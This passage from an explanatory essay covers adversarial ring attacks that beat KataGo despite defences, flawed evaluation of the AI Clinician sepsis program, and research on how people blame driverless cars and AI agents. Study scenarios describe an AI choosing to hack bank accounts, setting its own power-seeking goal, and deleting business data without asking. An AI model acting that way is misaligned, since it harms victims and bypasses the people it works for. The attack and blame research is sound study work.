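| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

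The nine rounds were an attempt to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, beat it with another kind of ring. To a human, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a different type, and ring attacks beat that too. The researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, which means training a program mainly on games against itself, because such a program never meets an opponent that chooses moves differently.

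The three defences made attacks require more computation and succeed less often against heavy search, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. KataGo is clearly strong on average, but that is poor evidence of how well it will play in a position that somebody has set up to exploit a weakness.

### The AI Clinician

In Go, the captured stones eventually show who was right. But a patient who dies or recovers might have done so under any treatment, so a single case can't show whether unusual medical advice was insight or error.

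Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Traditionally, they give fluids until the patient stops improving, then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes this practice and notes that how best to balance the two is still disputed.

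In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests a dose of each drug. Training rewarded survival and penalised death, so the program could favour a dose for its effect on the patient's eventual survival, even if the next blood-pressure reading did not justify it.

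The AI Clinician's advice often differed from what doctors had done. According to Best Practice AI's *researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions*, doctors had given close to the recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time and close to the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, 75% of the time the doctors had given less than the program recommended. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, a later study of similar programs, reports that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and that most give two to three litres of fluid first. A doctor who followed the AI Clinician might well look hasty to colleagues.

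The researchers applied the program to about 79,000 further cases, and IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the program's treatments were more likely to keep patients alive than the doctors' own. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) repeats an estimate that such a model could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But the cases all came from old records, and the main evidence was that patients did best when their doctors happened to give the doses the program would have recommended.

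Mortality can be lower among patients whose treatment matched a program's recommendations even if the program is useless. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and five die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 40 die. A program that recommends no vasopressor for anybody would match the doctors' decisions in the first group, where mortality is 5%, and differ from them in the second, where it is 40%. The program would seem to save lives, but only because the patients whose treatment it matched were less ill.

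Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this effect in real sepsis records. They trained a program of the same kind and plotted mortality against the gap between the dose it recommended and the dose the patient got. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, as one would hope. They drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anybody. Both curves were similar to the first, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable. Most doses in the records are small, so a large gap tends to mean the doctor gave a very high dose, and doctors give those to the sickest patients.

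More sophisticated statistics had a different problem, since they could exclude almost every patient. The standard method reweights past patients so that they resemble patients treated by the program. For each decision, it divides the probability that the program would choose the treatment given by the probability that the doctors would. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. If the program always recommends exactly one treatment, a single disagreement makes the weight zero. If program and doctor agree on half of all decisions, independently each time, a patient whose stay involves 13 decisions has a 1 in 8,192 chance of a nonzero weight.

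In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of 25 out of 3,855 patients counted toward the result, and their stays were less than a third of the usual length. One version of the method ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors', because its calculation included only patients who had needed neither drug nor fluid.

Three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, co-authored this critique. It shows that useless or harmful advice could have scored well on evidence of this kind, which leaves the claimed benefit with little support. It doesn't show that the program's advice was bad, because it did not test the published AI Clinician itself.

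More recent work on such systems hasn't removed the difficulty. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that training programs on old records relies on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which is rarely true. For example, a doctor may have treated a patient aggressively because the patient looked sicker than expected from his recorded measurements. The review recommends treating most of the programs' advice as a source of hypotheses, and testing the programs and their safety on new patients before using them to guide treatment.

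If the benefit were roughly as large as the estimate, a trial would not need to be very big. By the usual formula, about 200 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 13% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 13% to 12% would take about 17,000 in each group.

### Teaching grandmasters what the machine knows

Observers can become less baffled over time. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it and teach them to people.

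They began by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. At each step of a line, the network represents the board as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step. Such a *v* picks out something that the chosen line has more of than the rejected ones, and they treated it as a candidate concept.

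Many candidates were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder for fitting the patterns in human games too well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were, and had no names for them.

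Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and put it on that central square only after Black had chased it away with a pawn. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

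The evidence that the lesson worked is encouraging but thin. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores changed by whole puzzles and moved in both directions, as described, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3.

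The study also counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters got better at predicting the machine, which means they got better at chess only if the machine was right. Plenty of independent evidence shows that AlphaZero usually is right about chess, but a similar course based on the AI Clinician could have taught doctors to repeat its mistakes. The students in this study were also among the best chess players alive, so their results are weak evidence of what a passenger or a patient could learn.

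### Telling insight from error

A person who can't follow a machine's calculation can still have it repeated. A puzzling Go move, for example, can be examined by a stronger program, or by the same program with more time. The check has to be independent, though. People have used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai as well as KataGo, so a panel of top programs might have agreed that a doomed ring of stones was safe. An amateur would have been more useful on that panel than another program trained in the same way. The machine's own explanation isn't an independent check either, because it can sound right and be false.

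Repeating the calculation can expose an error with little effort. Gottesman and colleagues ran a simplified sepsis program five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the step that sorts patients into groups. The later runs matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A dose that depends on an arbitrary starting point is unlikely to reflect a real insight into sepsis. Matching results would not have ruled out an error, though, because all the runs used the same incomplete records and could have repeated the same error.

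Another test is to change the situation and see whether the choice still makes sense. In the chess puzzle, the sacrifice works when the pawn has moved and fails when it hasn't, as it should. Gottesman and colleagues describe a medical program that failed such a test. It recommended putting patients on a ventilator noticeably more often than doctors did, which might have looked like a discovery. When the researchers also allowed it to recommend fluids and vasopressors, the excess disappeared. The program had been recognising patients who needed more care and recommending the only treatment available to it.

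If people may try to exploit a system, the changed conditions should include a determined opponent. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by professionals, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. In ordinary use, few opponents play the particular bad moves that expose it.

Even a correct calculation may serve the wrong goal. Later in the same game as move 37, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo's designers had built it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. The move looks slack to someone counting points but reasonable if the only goal is to win, which is what people had asked for in Go.

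The AI Clinician's goal is less obviously the right one. Its training scored treatments by whether patients survived, but high doses of vasopressors can cut off blood to the fingers and toes, and a patient may care about losing them. Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to help decide what such programs optimise. Recomputing the dose wouldn't reveal a problem with the goal, because a second program with the same goal would give the same advice.

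## How people judge machines that take risks

Most people who watch a machine take a risk can't rerun its calculation or inspect its sensor log, so they judge it in roughly the way they judge one another. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues describe that process in their path model of blame. The model breaks the judgement into questions about whoever, or whatever, may deserve the blame:

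1. Cause: did it bring about the bad event? If not, there is nothing to blame it for.
2. Intention: did it do so on purpose?
3. Reasons: if it acted on purpose, did it have a good reason? A good reason reduces the blame.
4. Obligation: if it did not act on purpose, was it supposed to prevent the event?
5. Capacity: if so, could it have foreseen and prevented the event?

Suppose a child runs out just ahead of a driverless car, which brakes but hits her. Onlookers will probably agree that the car hit the child, did not mean to, and was supposed to avoid her. They may disagree about whether it could have avoided her, because they have to guess how quickly it can detect a child and stop. Someone who overestimates how quickly the car can stop will blame it for a crash it couldn't prevent, while someone who underestimates its sensors may excuse a reaction that came too late.

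People's guess about a machine's abilities also affects how they judge it when nothing goes wrong. A car that keeps its speed past a parked van does so on purpose, so people judge whether it had a good reason. Someone who doesn't know that its sensors cover the space behind the van will think it gambled. A high opinion of the car's abilities should therefore make people more accepting of the close pass and less forgiving of a collision.

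Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 199 American mock jurors, who read about accidents involving generative AI. Participants said whether the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it had each contributed to the harm, and usually whether each had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. They then divided the fault in percentages. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the one with more of the remaining factors got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But parties judged identically on these questions got shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The model therefore predicts fairly well who gets more blame, but not how much. The test also shows little about how people form beliefs about capacity, because the short accident descriptions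 largely supplied the answers.

### Knowing how it turned out

People usually judge a risk after they have learned the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles together with their outcomes. In one case a doctor chose to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, although they had all the information the decision-maker had. Students who were asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings.

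In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found that hindsight can make people more likely to judge a decision negligent. One group considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group, acting as jurors after a flood, saw parallel evidence and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was needed, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. The jurors also rated the flood as more likely than the first group did. A procedure meant to reduce the effect of hindsight made no significant difference.

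In Hand's terms, hindsight raises the onlooker's estimate of *P*, the probability of harm. Outcome bias can distort the verdict even if that estimate stays the same. Either could make a justified risk look negligent, whether a person or a machine took it. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper on robot errors, adds that hindsight can lead people to blame the victim.

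The outcome may affect blame more when a machine is driving than when a human is. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a collision without injury and a collision with injury. Half read that the driver was an autonomous system with "an impeccable safety record", and half that it was an experienced human with an equally good record. On average, participants blamed the machine more than the human after a collision, but not after a near miss. In a second experiment with 200 people, participants tended to blame the machine slightly less than the human after a near miss.

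This seems to conflict with *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, in which 396 people judged vehicles that had hit pedestrians. The severity of the crash did not affect how much they blamed any type of vehicle, although they blamed the government more for severe crashes. Both results could be right, because the large change in the first study was between a near miss and a crash, while the second study compared only crashes. The first study may also exaggerate the effect, because its participants read all the endings of an incident one after another, which encourages comparison.

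### Why the experiments disagree about machines

The best-known studies of blame for automated cars seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues) found that people judged the machine less harshly, while *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that they judged it more harshly.

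Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the second was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver far more than the main driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the second driver was a machine.

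In the other version, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both were at fault. In the first study, 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale combining blame with causal responsibility. A machine driver averaged 57 with a human as backup and 68 with another machine as backup, although the driving was identical. The gap between human and machine was also about 17 points in a second study, but fell to 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles. In a nationally representative American sample of 2,000 people, it was only 2.6 points. The direction of the effect is well established, but the early studies probably overstate its size.

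Franklin and colleagues asked people to judge stories in which a single driver, either human or machine, made a mistake and crashed. In the first study, 198 people read six stories each, and in the second, 317 people read five each. Both groups blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes, although the second study was inconclusive about simple situations. This difference was small compared with the effect of the situation's difficulty. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

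The designs differ in whether participants had a human to blame. Awad and colleagues compared two parties to the same crash, so participants could shift blame from one to the other. Franklin and colleagues compared separate crashes, so participants who read about a machine had no human driver to consider. Awad and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When both drivers could have prevented the death, the machine averaged 60 points as main driver and 49 as backup, but 76 when it drove alone. The single-driver experiments are therefore the better guide for a driverless taxi, while a car whose owner is expected to keep watch is closer to the shared-driving case.

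But people don't always blame a machine less when a human is present. Liu and Du found in a *Risk Analysis* study that people blamed a partly automated car's software and its manufacturer more than its driver, as reported in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. The study's wording may explain this result. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". A braking system malfunction sounds like something a manufacturer should have prevented, while anyone can be inattentive for a moment.

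People may also blame human drivers unfairly. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her car and its manufacturer were for a crash, how aware she would have been of the situation, and whether she could have taken control successfully. They blamed the driver even though she could not reasonably have avoided the crash. Someone who has been letting the software drive needs time to work out what is happening, like the PATH engineer with his newspaper.

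Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from judging machines more harshly than humans. Rachlinski reports in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* that 967 American trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. Higher expectations of the machine could justify assigning it more liability, but they can't explain why the same injury should count as more serious.

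People may blame an automated car's maker even when another driver caused the crash. De Freitas and colleagues studied such cases in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023). Participants focused on the fact that the person inside the automated car had not been in control. They imagined that person driving and concluded that he or she would have handled the situation better. Under the path model, the judgment would normally end at the first question, because the automated car did not cause the crash. But imagining a better driver makes the car's presence look like part of the cause. People may also be imagining a driver who knows what is about to happen and reacts instantly.

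### What people think the machine could have done

One of Zhang and colleagues' six incidents didn't fit the pattern. Participants blamed the human driver more than the machine when pedestrians stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that people expect a human to realise that passengers getting off a bus may cross the road. In the other incidents the danger appeared suddenly, and people might expect a machine to react faster than a human.

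They tested this in the second experiment by varying the amount of warning. In one story, a pedestrian who stepped out had either been facing the road and looking both ways or facing away from it. In another, two people by the road were having either a fierce quarrel or a pleasant conversation before one of them stepped out. Participants blamed the human more when the warning signs were clear and the machine more when the signs were weak. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted it.

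If this explanation is right, people judge machines using a rough idea of what machines are good at, rather than simply assuming they have human limits, and blame them more when those abilities should have helped. That rough idea can also be wrong. For example, an onlooker might assume that a driverless car can't predict what bus passengers will do when its software can, and so excuse the car for taking too little care.

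A general dislike of machines is a less likely explanation, at least in these experiments. In the first one, blame had almost no correlation with how much participants had trusted driverless cars beforehand. Their trust in the car after the incident did correlate with that earlier trust, at about 0.6, compared with less than 0.3 for human drivers. The researchers tentatively suggest that people think of driverless cars as all alike. That is somewhat reasonable, because cars in a fleet often run the same software, so a fault in one is better evidence about the others than one person's bad driving is about other people.

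Other results are harder to reconcile with a belief that machines are more capable. Franklin and colleagues' participants rated the same situations as harder for a machine than for a human, and were somewhat more likely to have expected the machine to make a mistake. The path model predicts that people blame an agent less when they think it is less able to prevent harm, yet participants blamed the machine more. Franklin and colleagues suggest that participants may have held machines to a higher standard regardless of how capable they thought machines were, but the data can't confirm this. Participants were also asked whether they had expected a mistake only after reading several stories in which the driver made one, which may have affected their answers.

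*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the two-driver research, included ratings of competence. Participants rated human and machine drivers as about equally competent, and these ratings did not explain why they blamed the machine less. Both drivers were rated less competent in a study that asked after the crash than in one that asked beforehand. This fits the hindsight research, since a bad outcome seems to change people's view of the driver's ability as well as the decision. But a general rating of competence may miss a specific expectation that affects blame, since someone can think a machine is an average driver overall and still expect it to brake instantly.

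None of these experiments varied what participants were told about a machine's sensors or response time and then measured how reckless its driving looked, so the evidence that people misjudge fast machines by applying human limits to them is indirect. Researchers could test the claim directly by showing everyone the same video of a car passing close to a parked van, and telling one group that the car responds in 0.2 seconds and another that it needs 1.5 seconds. If ignorance of the car's abilities causes the misjudgement, the first group should find the pass less reckless. If both groups disapprove equally, the cause is something else, perhaps a higher standard for machines or a dislike of close passes whoever makes them. A second video ending in a collision would show whether the same information makes people less forgiving of a crash.

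### When the machine chooses how to reach a goal

With an AI agent, people have even less to go on, because they can't compare its reflexes with their own or watch it approach a hazard. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which somebody loses money after an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first, which had 50 participants, a user told the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. Blame averaged 78 out of 100 for the AI and 45 for the user.

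Two more experiments, with about 160 participants each, changed who chose the hacking and swapped the roles of human and AI. The table shows the average blame.

| What happened | Who gave the instruction | Who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A human told an AI to hack the accounts | Human: 87 | AI: 47 |
| A human told an AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | Human: 50 | AI: 74 |
| An AI told a human to hack the accounts | AI: 57 | Human: 87 |
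| An AI told a human to make money, and the human chose hacking | AI: 26 | Human: 94 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI for doing the same thing. The difference was largest when the hacker was following orders, with 87 points of blame for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as a tool. Blame for the AI stayed at about 73 when it had still more freedom, setting its own goal of gaining power and then choosing hacking as a way to get money.

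Participants also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses when it chose the hacking itself (69) than when the user ordered it (52), although the hacking was the same. They may have inferred foresight from freedom of choice. This matters for negligence because a system can have a lot of freedom and still be bad at predicting the effects of its actions, and people who assume otherwise will misjudge what it could foresee.

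Hacking a bank is deliberate wrongdoing, so most of these results provide little evidence about how people judge carelessness. One experiment is more relevant because it added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had learned in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. This is roughly the distinction between recklessness and negligence, and the law treats recklessness more severely. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, but the user's instruction also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew. Adding the developer reduced what participants attributed to the user but hardly affected their judgement of the AI.

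People hold some machines themselves partly responsible for harm. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 26 things, from a rock to an adult human, on how wrong it would be for each to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible. On these ratings, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software scored highest of the 14 AI systems, at about the level of a chimpanzee and below a corporation. A program that plays the board game Diplomacy scored highest of the AI systems on planning and self-control, but relatively low on moral responsibility.

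A court can't collect damages from software, so any blame people place on it has to be reassigned or dropped. In Nguyen and colleagues' mock-juror experiment, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of the two cases they read. One assigned it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI.

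In 71 of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user when it was excluded. One might have expected that share to pass to the company, as an employee's fault often passes to an employer. Much of the shift could be arithmetic, because a participant who keeps everyone else's shares in proportion will raise them all. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could correct for that, blame still shifted from the company to the victim or the user. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. No comparison group repeated the task without the explanation, so some of these changes may just be people answering differently the second time.

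## What standard a machine's action should be held to

The experiments on blame show how people judge machines, but deciding how people should judge them requires a standard of care, the level of care against which we measure conduct. Courts compare a human driver with a reasonably careful person. It is less clear what standard should apply to an automated driver that reacts in 0.2 seconds and watches every direction at once.

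Suppose a driverless car passes a row of parked cars faster than a careful person would, and somebody calls it negligent. Its defender could argue that the speed was justified.

1. An act is negligent only if its risk, given what the actor knew and could do, was greater than reasonable care allows.
2. The car's sensors and reactions kept the risk at or below that of a careful human driving normally.
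3. Reasonable care allows any act that is no riskier than that.

If all three premises are true, the car was not negligent. The first is mostly right, the second is hard to establish for a particular act, and the third is false unless we amend it.

### Driving in ways others can recognise

The argument starts by making negligence depend on risk alone, but people on the road also rely on one another to behave in familiar ways. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that when human drivers run into the back of automated cars at low speed, it is usually because the automated car did something unexpected, such as braking hard for no visible reason. The driver behind normally gets the blame. Koopman and Widen would still count every one of these crashes against an automated fleet's safety record, even if the fleet had twice as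 many as human drivers have and was at fault in none of them.

Another example is a left turn based on a real robotaxi collision. At night, an automated car begins to turn across the path of a speeding car. The speeding car is in a turn-only lane, so the software predicts that it will slow down to turn. Instead it keeps going, and the automated car stops right in front of it. The other driver may deserve most of the blame, but traffic was so light that the automated car could probably have let him pass and lost almost no time.

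The defender can accept both examples and keep the premise. As with rolling through a stop sign, a manoeuvre's risk includes the chance of startling other drivers and the chance that they will break a rule. The examples therefore make it harder to show that the car was as safe as a careful human, but negligence can still be a matter of risk.

Traffic laws are a more serious problem for a defence based on risk. Under an American doctrine called negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically negligent, and nobody has to estimate the risk. Koopman and Widen want machines to obey traffic laws too, and say that designers who find a law too strict should lobby to change it. Tesla had to recall cars that didn't come to a full stop at stop signs. A rule like this will sometimes condemn a safe act, but a witness can see whether a car stopped without knowing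 the probability of harm. So where a specific law applies, negligence doesn't depend only on risk. The defence might still work for a car that passes parked cars within the speed limit.

Koopman and Widen say a machine drives negligently if it does something that would be negligent in a human driver under the relevant conditions. A person who kept her speed past the parked cars would be negligent, so on a literal reading of their definition, a machine that does the same seems negligent too.

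The standard depends a lot on what counts as a condition. If a friend had just checked behind every parked car and waved a driver through, the driver could reasonably keep her speed. A machine whose sensors cover the same space seems to be in the same position. Fast reactions are harder to treat as a condition because no human driver has them, so we must either imagine an impossible person or ignore the advantage. Koopman and Widen doubt that the public will accept deaths from flagrant traffic violations that it wouldn't excuse in a competent human, even if fewer people die overall. That is a good reason to make machines stop at red lights, but a weaker reason to ignore the effect of reaction time on risk.

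### What a fleet's record can establish

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published some of the best independent evidence on how driverless cars compare with people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, first had to make reports of driverless and human crashes comparable. During the study period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

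Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, so Waymo does not resemble Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet.

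With only 64 crashes, chance could have shifted the result somewhat. By the usual calculation, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. In individual cities, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Some features of the study may make Waymo look safer than it is. Its cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo also supplied its own mileage data. And its cars are newer than most, and Koopman and Widen warn that people can credit the driving software with gains that come from equipment such as automatic emergency braking.

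Other features of the comparison may make Waymo look less safe than it is. Teoh and colleagues included every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that someone did report. Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile. If the human figures include freeway miles, they make people look safer than they are on city streets.

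The study gives the defence only limited support, because it compares Waymo with the average driver, while the defence claims that the car was as safe as a careful human. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted. A careful person would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. Many people may manage that, but we can't tell from the study.

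Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose human drivers who keep their speed past parked cars hit a child once in 2 million passes, as in the earlier example. A machine hits one only once in 20 million passes when its cameras work. But on one pass in 1,000 the low sun blinds them, and then the chance of hitting a child is 1 in 10,000. (Again, the figures are invented.) Over 20 million passes, the human drivers would hit ten children. The machines would hit three, one on an ordinary pass and two while blinded.

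This fleet has 70% fewer collisions than the human drivers, but two thirds of its collisions happen when the car should have slowed down. Slowing down costs 50 cents, while the expected harm from passing while blinded is $500. The car was negligent if it could detect that it was blinded. If it couldn't, the developer may have been negligent for failing to find the fault.

The fleet's record is still useful for judging an odd-looking pass that ends safely. The cameras were working in 999 of 1,000 such passes, so a bystander who films one should hesitate before calling it negligent. The record is much less reassuring after a collision, because the chance that the cameras weren't working rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 3.

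The law already decides a person's guilt on the facts of the case, though a good record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen note that someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get a "coupon for one free homicide". Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement published by Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than a viral video or an isolated incident. He is right when it comes to deciding whether self-driving cars belong on the road, but to find out whether one of them was negligent, investigators need to know what it detected and when.

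The developer usually holds that evidence and often also supplies the estimate of risk. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo shares its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. Even with the sensor log, somebody has to work out what a careful human would have done, which requires a model called a reference driver. Waymo builds its own.

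This is a reason to check developers' estimates rather than dismiss them. Teoh and colleagues reclassified the crashes themselves. According to UN News (2026), a new United Nations regulation will require an audited safety management system and a device that records safety data. But an estimate that nobody outside the company can check shouldn't be used to clear a car that has hit someone.

### Whether matching a careful person is enough

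Hand's test doesn't give a machine an allowance equal to a careful person's risk, although the last step of the defence assumes one. Suppose a careful person slows down for the parked cars and still has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting a child, and a machine with faster reactions has the same chance at a higher speed. With the earlier value of $5 million for the injury, the expected harm is 50 cents for each. If the machine could halve its risk by slowing down and losing one second, worth 5 cents, it would avoid 25 cents of expected harm. It is therefore negligent if it doesn't slow down, even though it is exactly as safe as the careful person.

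The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, so failing to match a careful person doesn't prove negligence. In the original parked-car example, the machine that kept its speed passed Hand's test, although it took more risk than a careful person who slowed down.

*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) shows how much safety could be lost if machines imitated human choices. The researchers reviewed more than 5,000 serious crashes and imagined that every car was self-driving. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of the crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. Cars that perceived perfectly and were never incapacitated would therefore prevent about a third of the crashes. Decisions such as speeding or following too closely contributed to about 40%. Cars would have to put safety before speed and convenience to prevent most of the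 remaining two-thirds.

Waymo's 68% reduction suggests that its cars do more than drive like alert people. The comparison with the older study is rough, because that study covered more serious crashes and assumed that all the other cars were automated too.

Hand's test also applies to the decision to leave out a sensor, so even if greater ability creates a greater duty, developers can't escape that duty simply by building a less capable machine. A company that omits a cheap sensor that would have prevented many injuries has been negligent at the design stage. The duty doesn't require machines to move very slowly everywhere, because it ends when the burden of the next precaution would exceed the harm it prevents.

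The defence could instead rest on the claim that reasonable care allows an act if no further precaution was worth the burden. It would then no longer depend on the comparison with a careful human, but that comparison would remain a rough guide to how much risk people already tolerate from one another, and regulators can test cars against it more easily than they can check every possible precaution.

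### Who gains and who is at risk

Hand's test adds up costs and harms without considering who bears them. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that who bears them matters when a crash is unavoidable. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can only hit them or swerve into a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, even though swerving would endanger one person instead of three, because the students recklessly created the danger. He thinks she should swerve if the three were instead marathon runners who had followed misleading signs.

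He applies similar reasoning to passengers. Someone who chooses to ride in a self-driving car should know that it might endanger others. Suppose a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or plunge into a ravine with its passenger. The passenger isn't to blame, but he took part in creating the risk and the sunbather didn't. A human driver might be allowed to save herself. A programmer's own life isn't at stake, so by default she should make the car put more of the risk on the passenger. For example, the car could choose at random, with the odds tilted slightly against the passenger.

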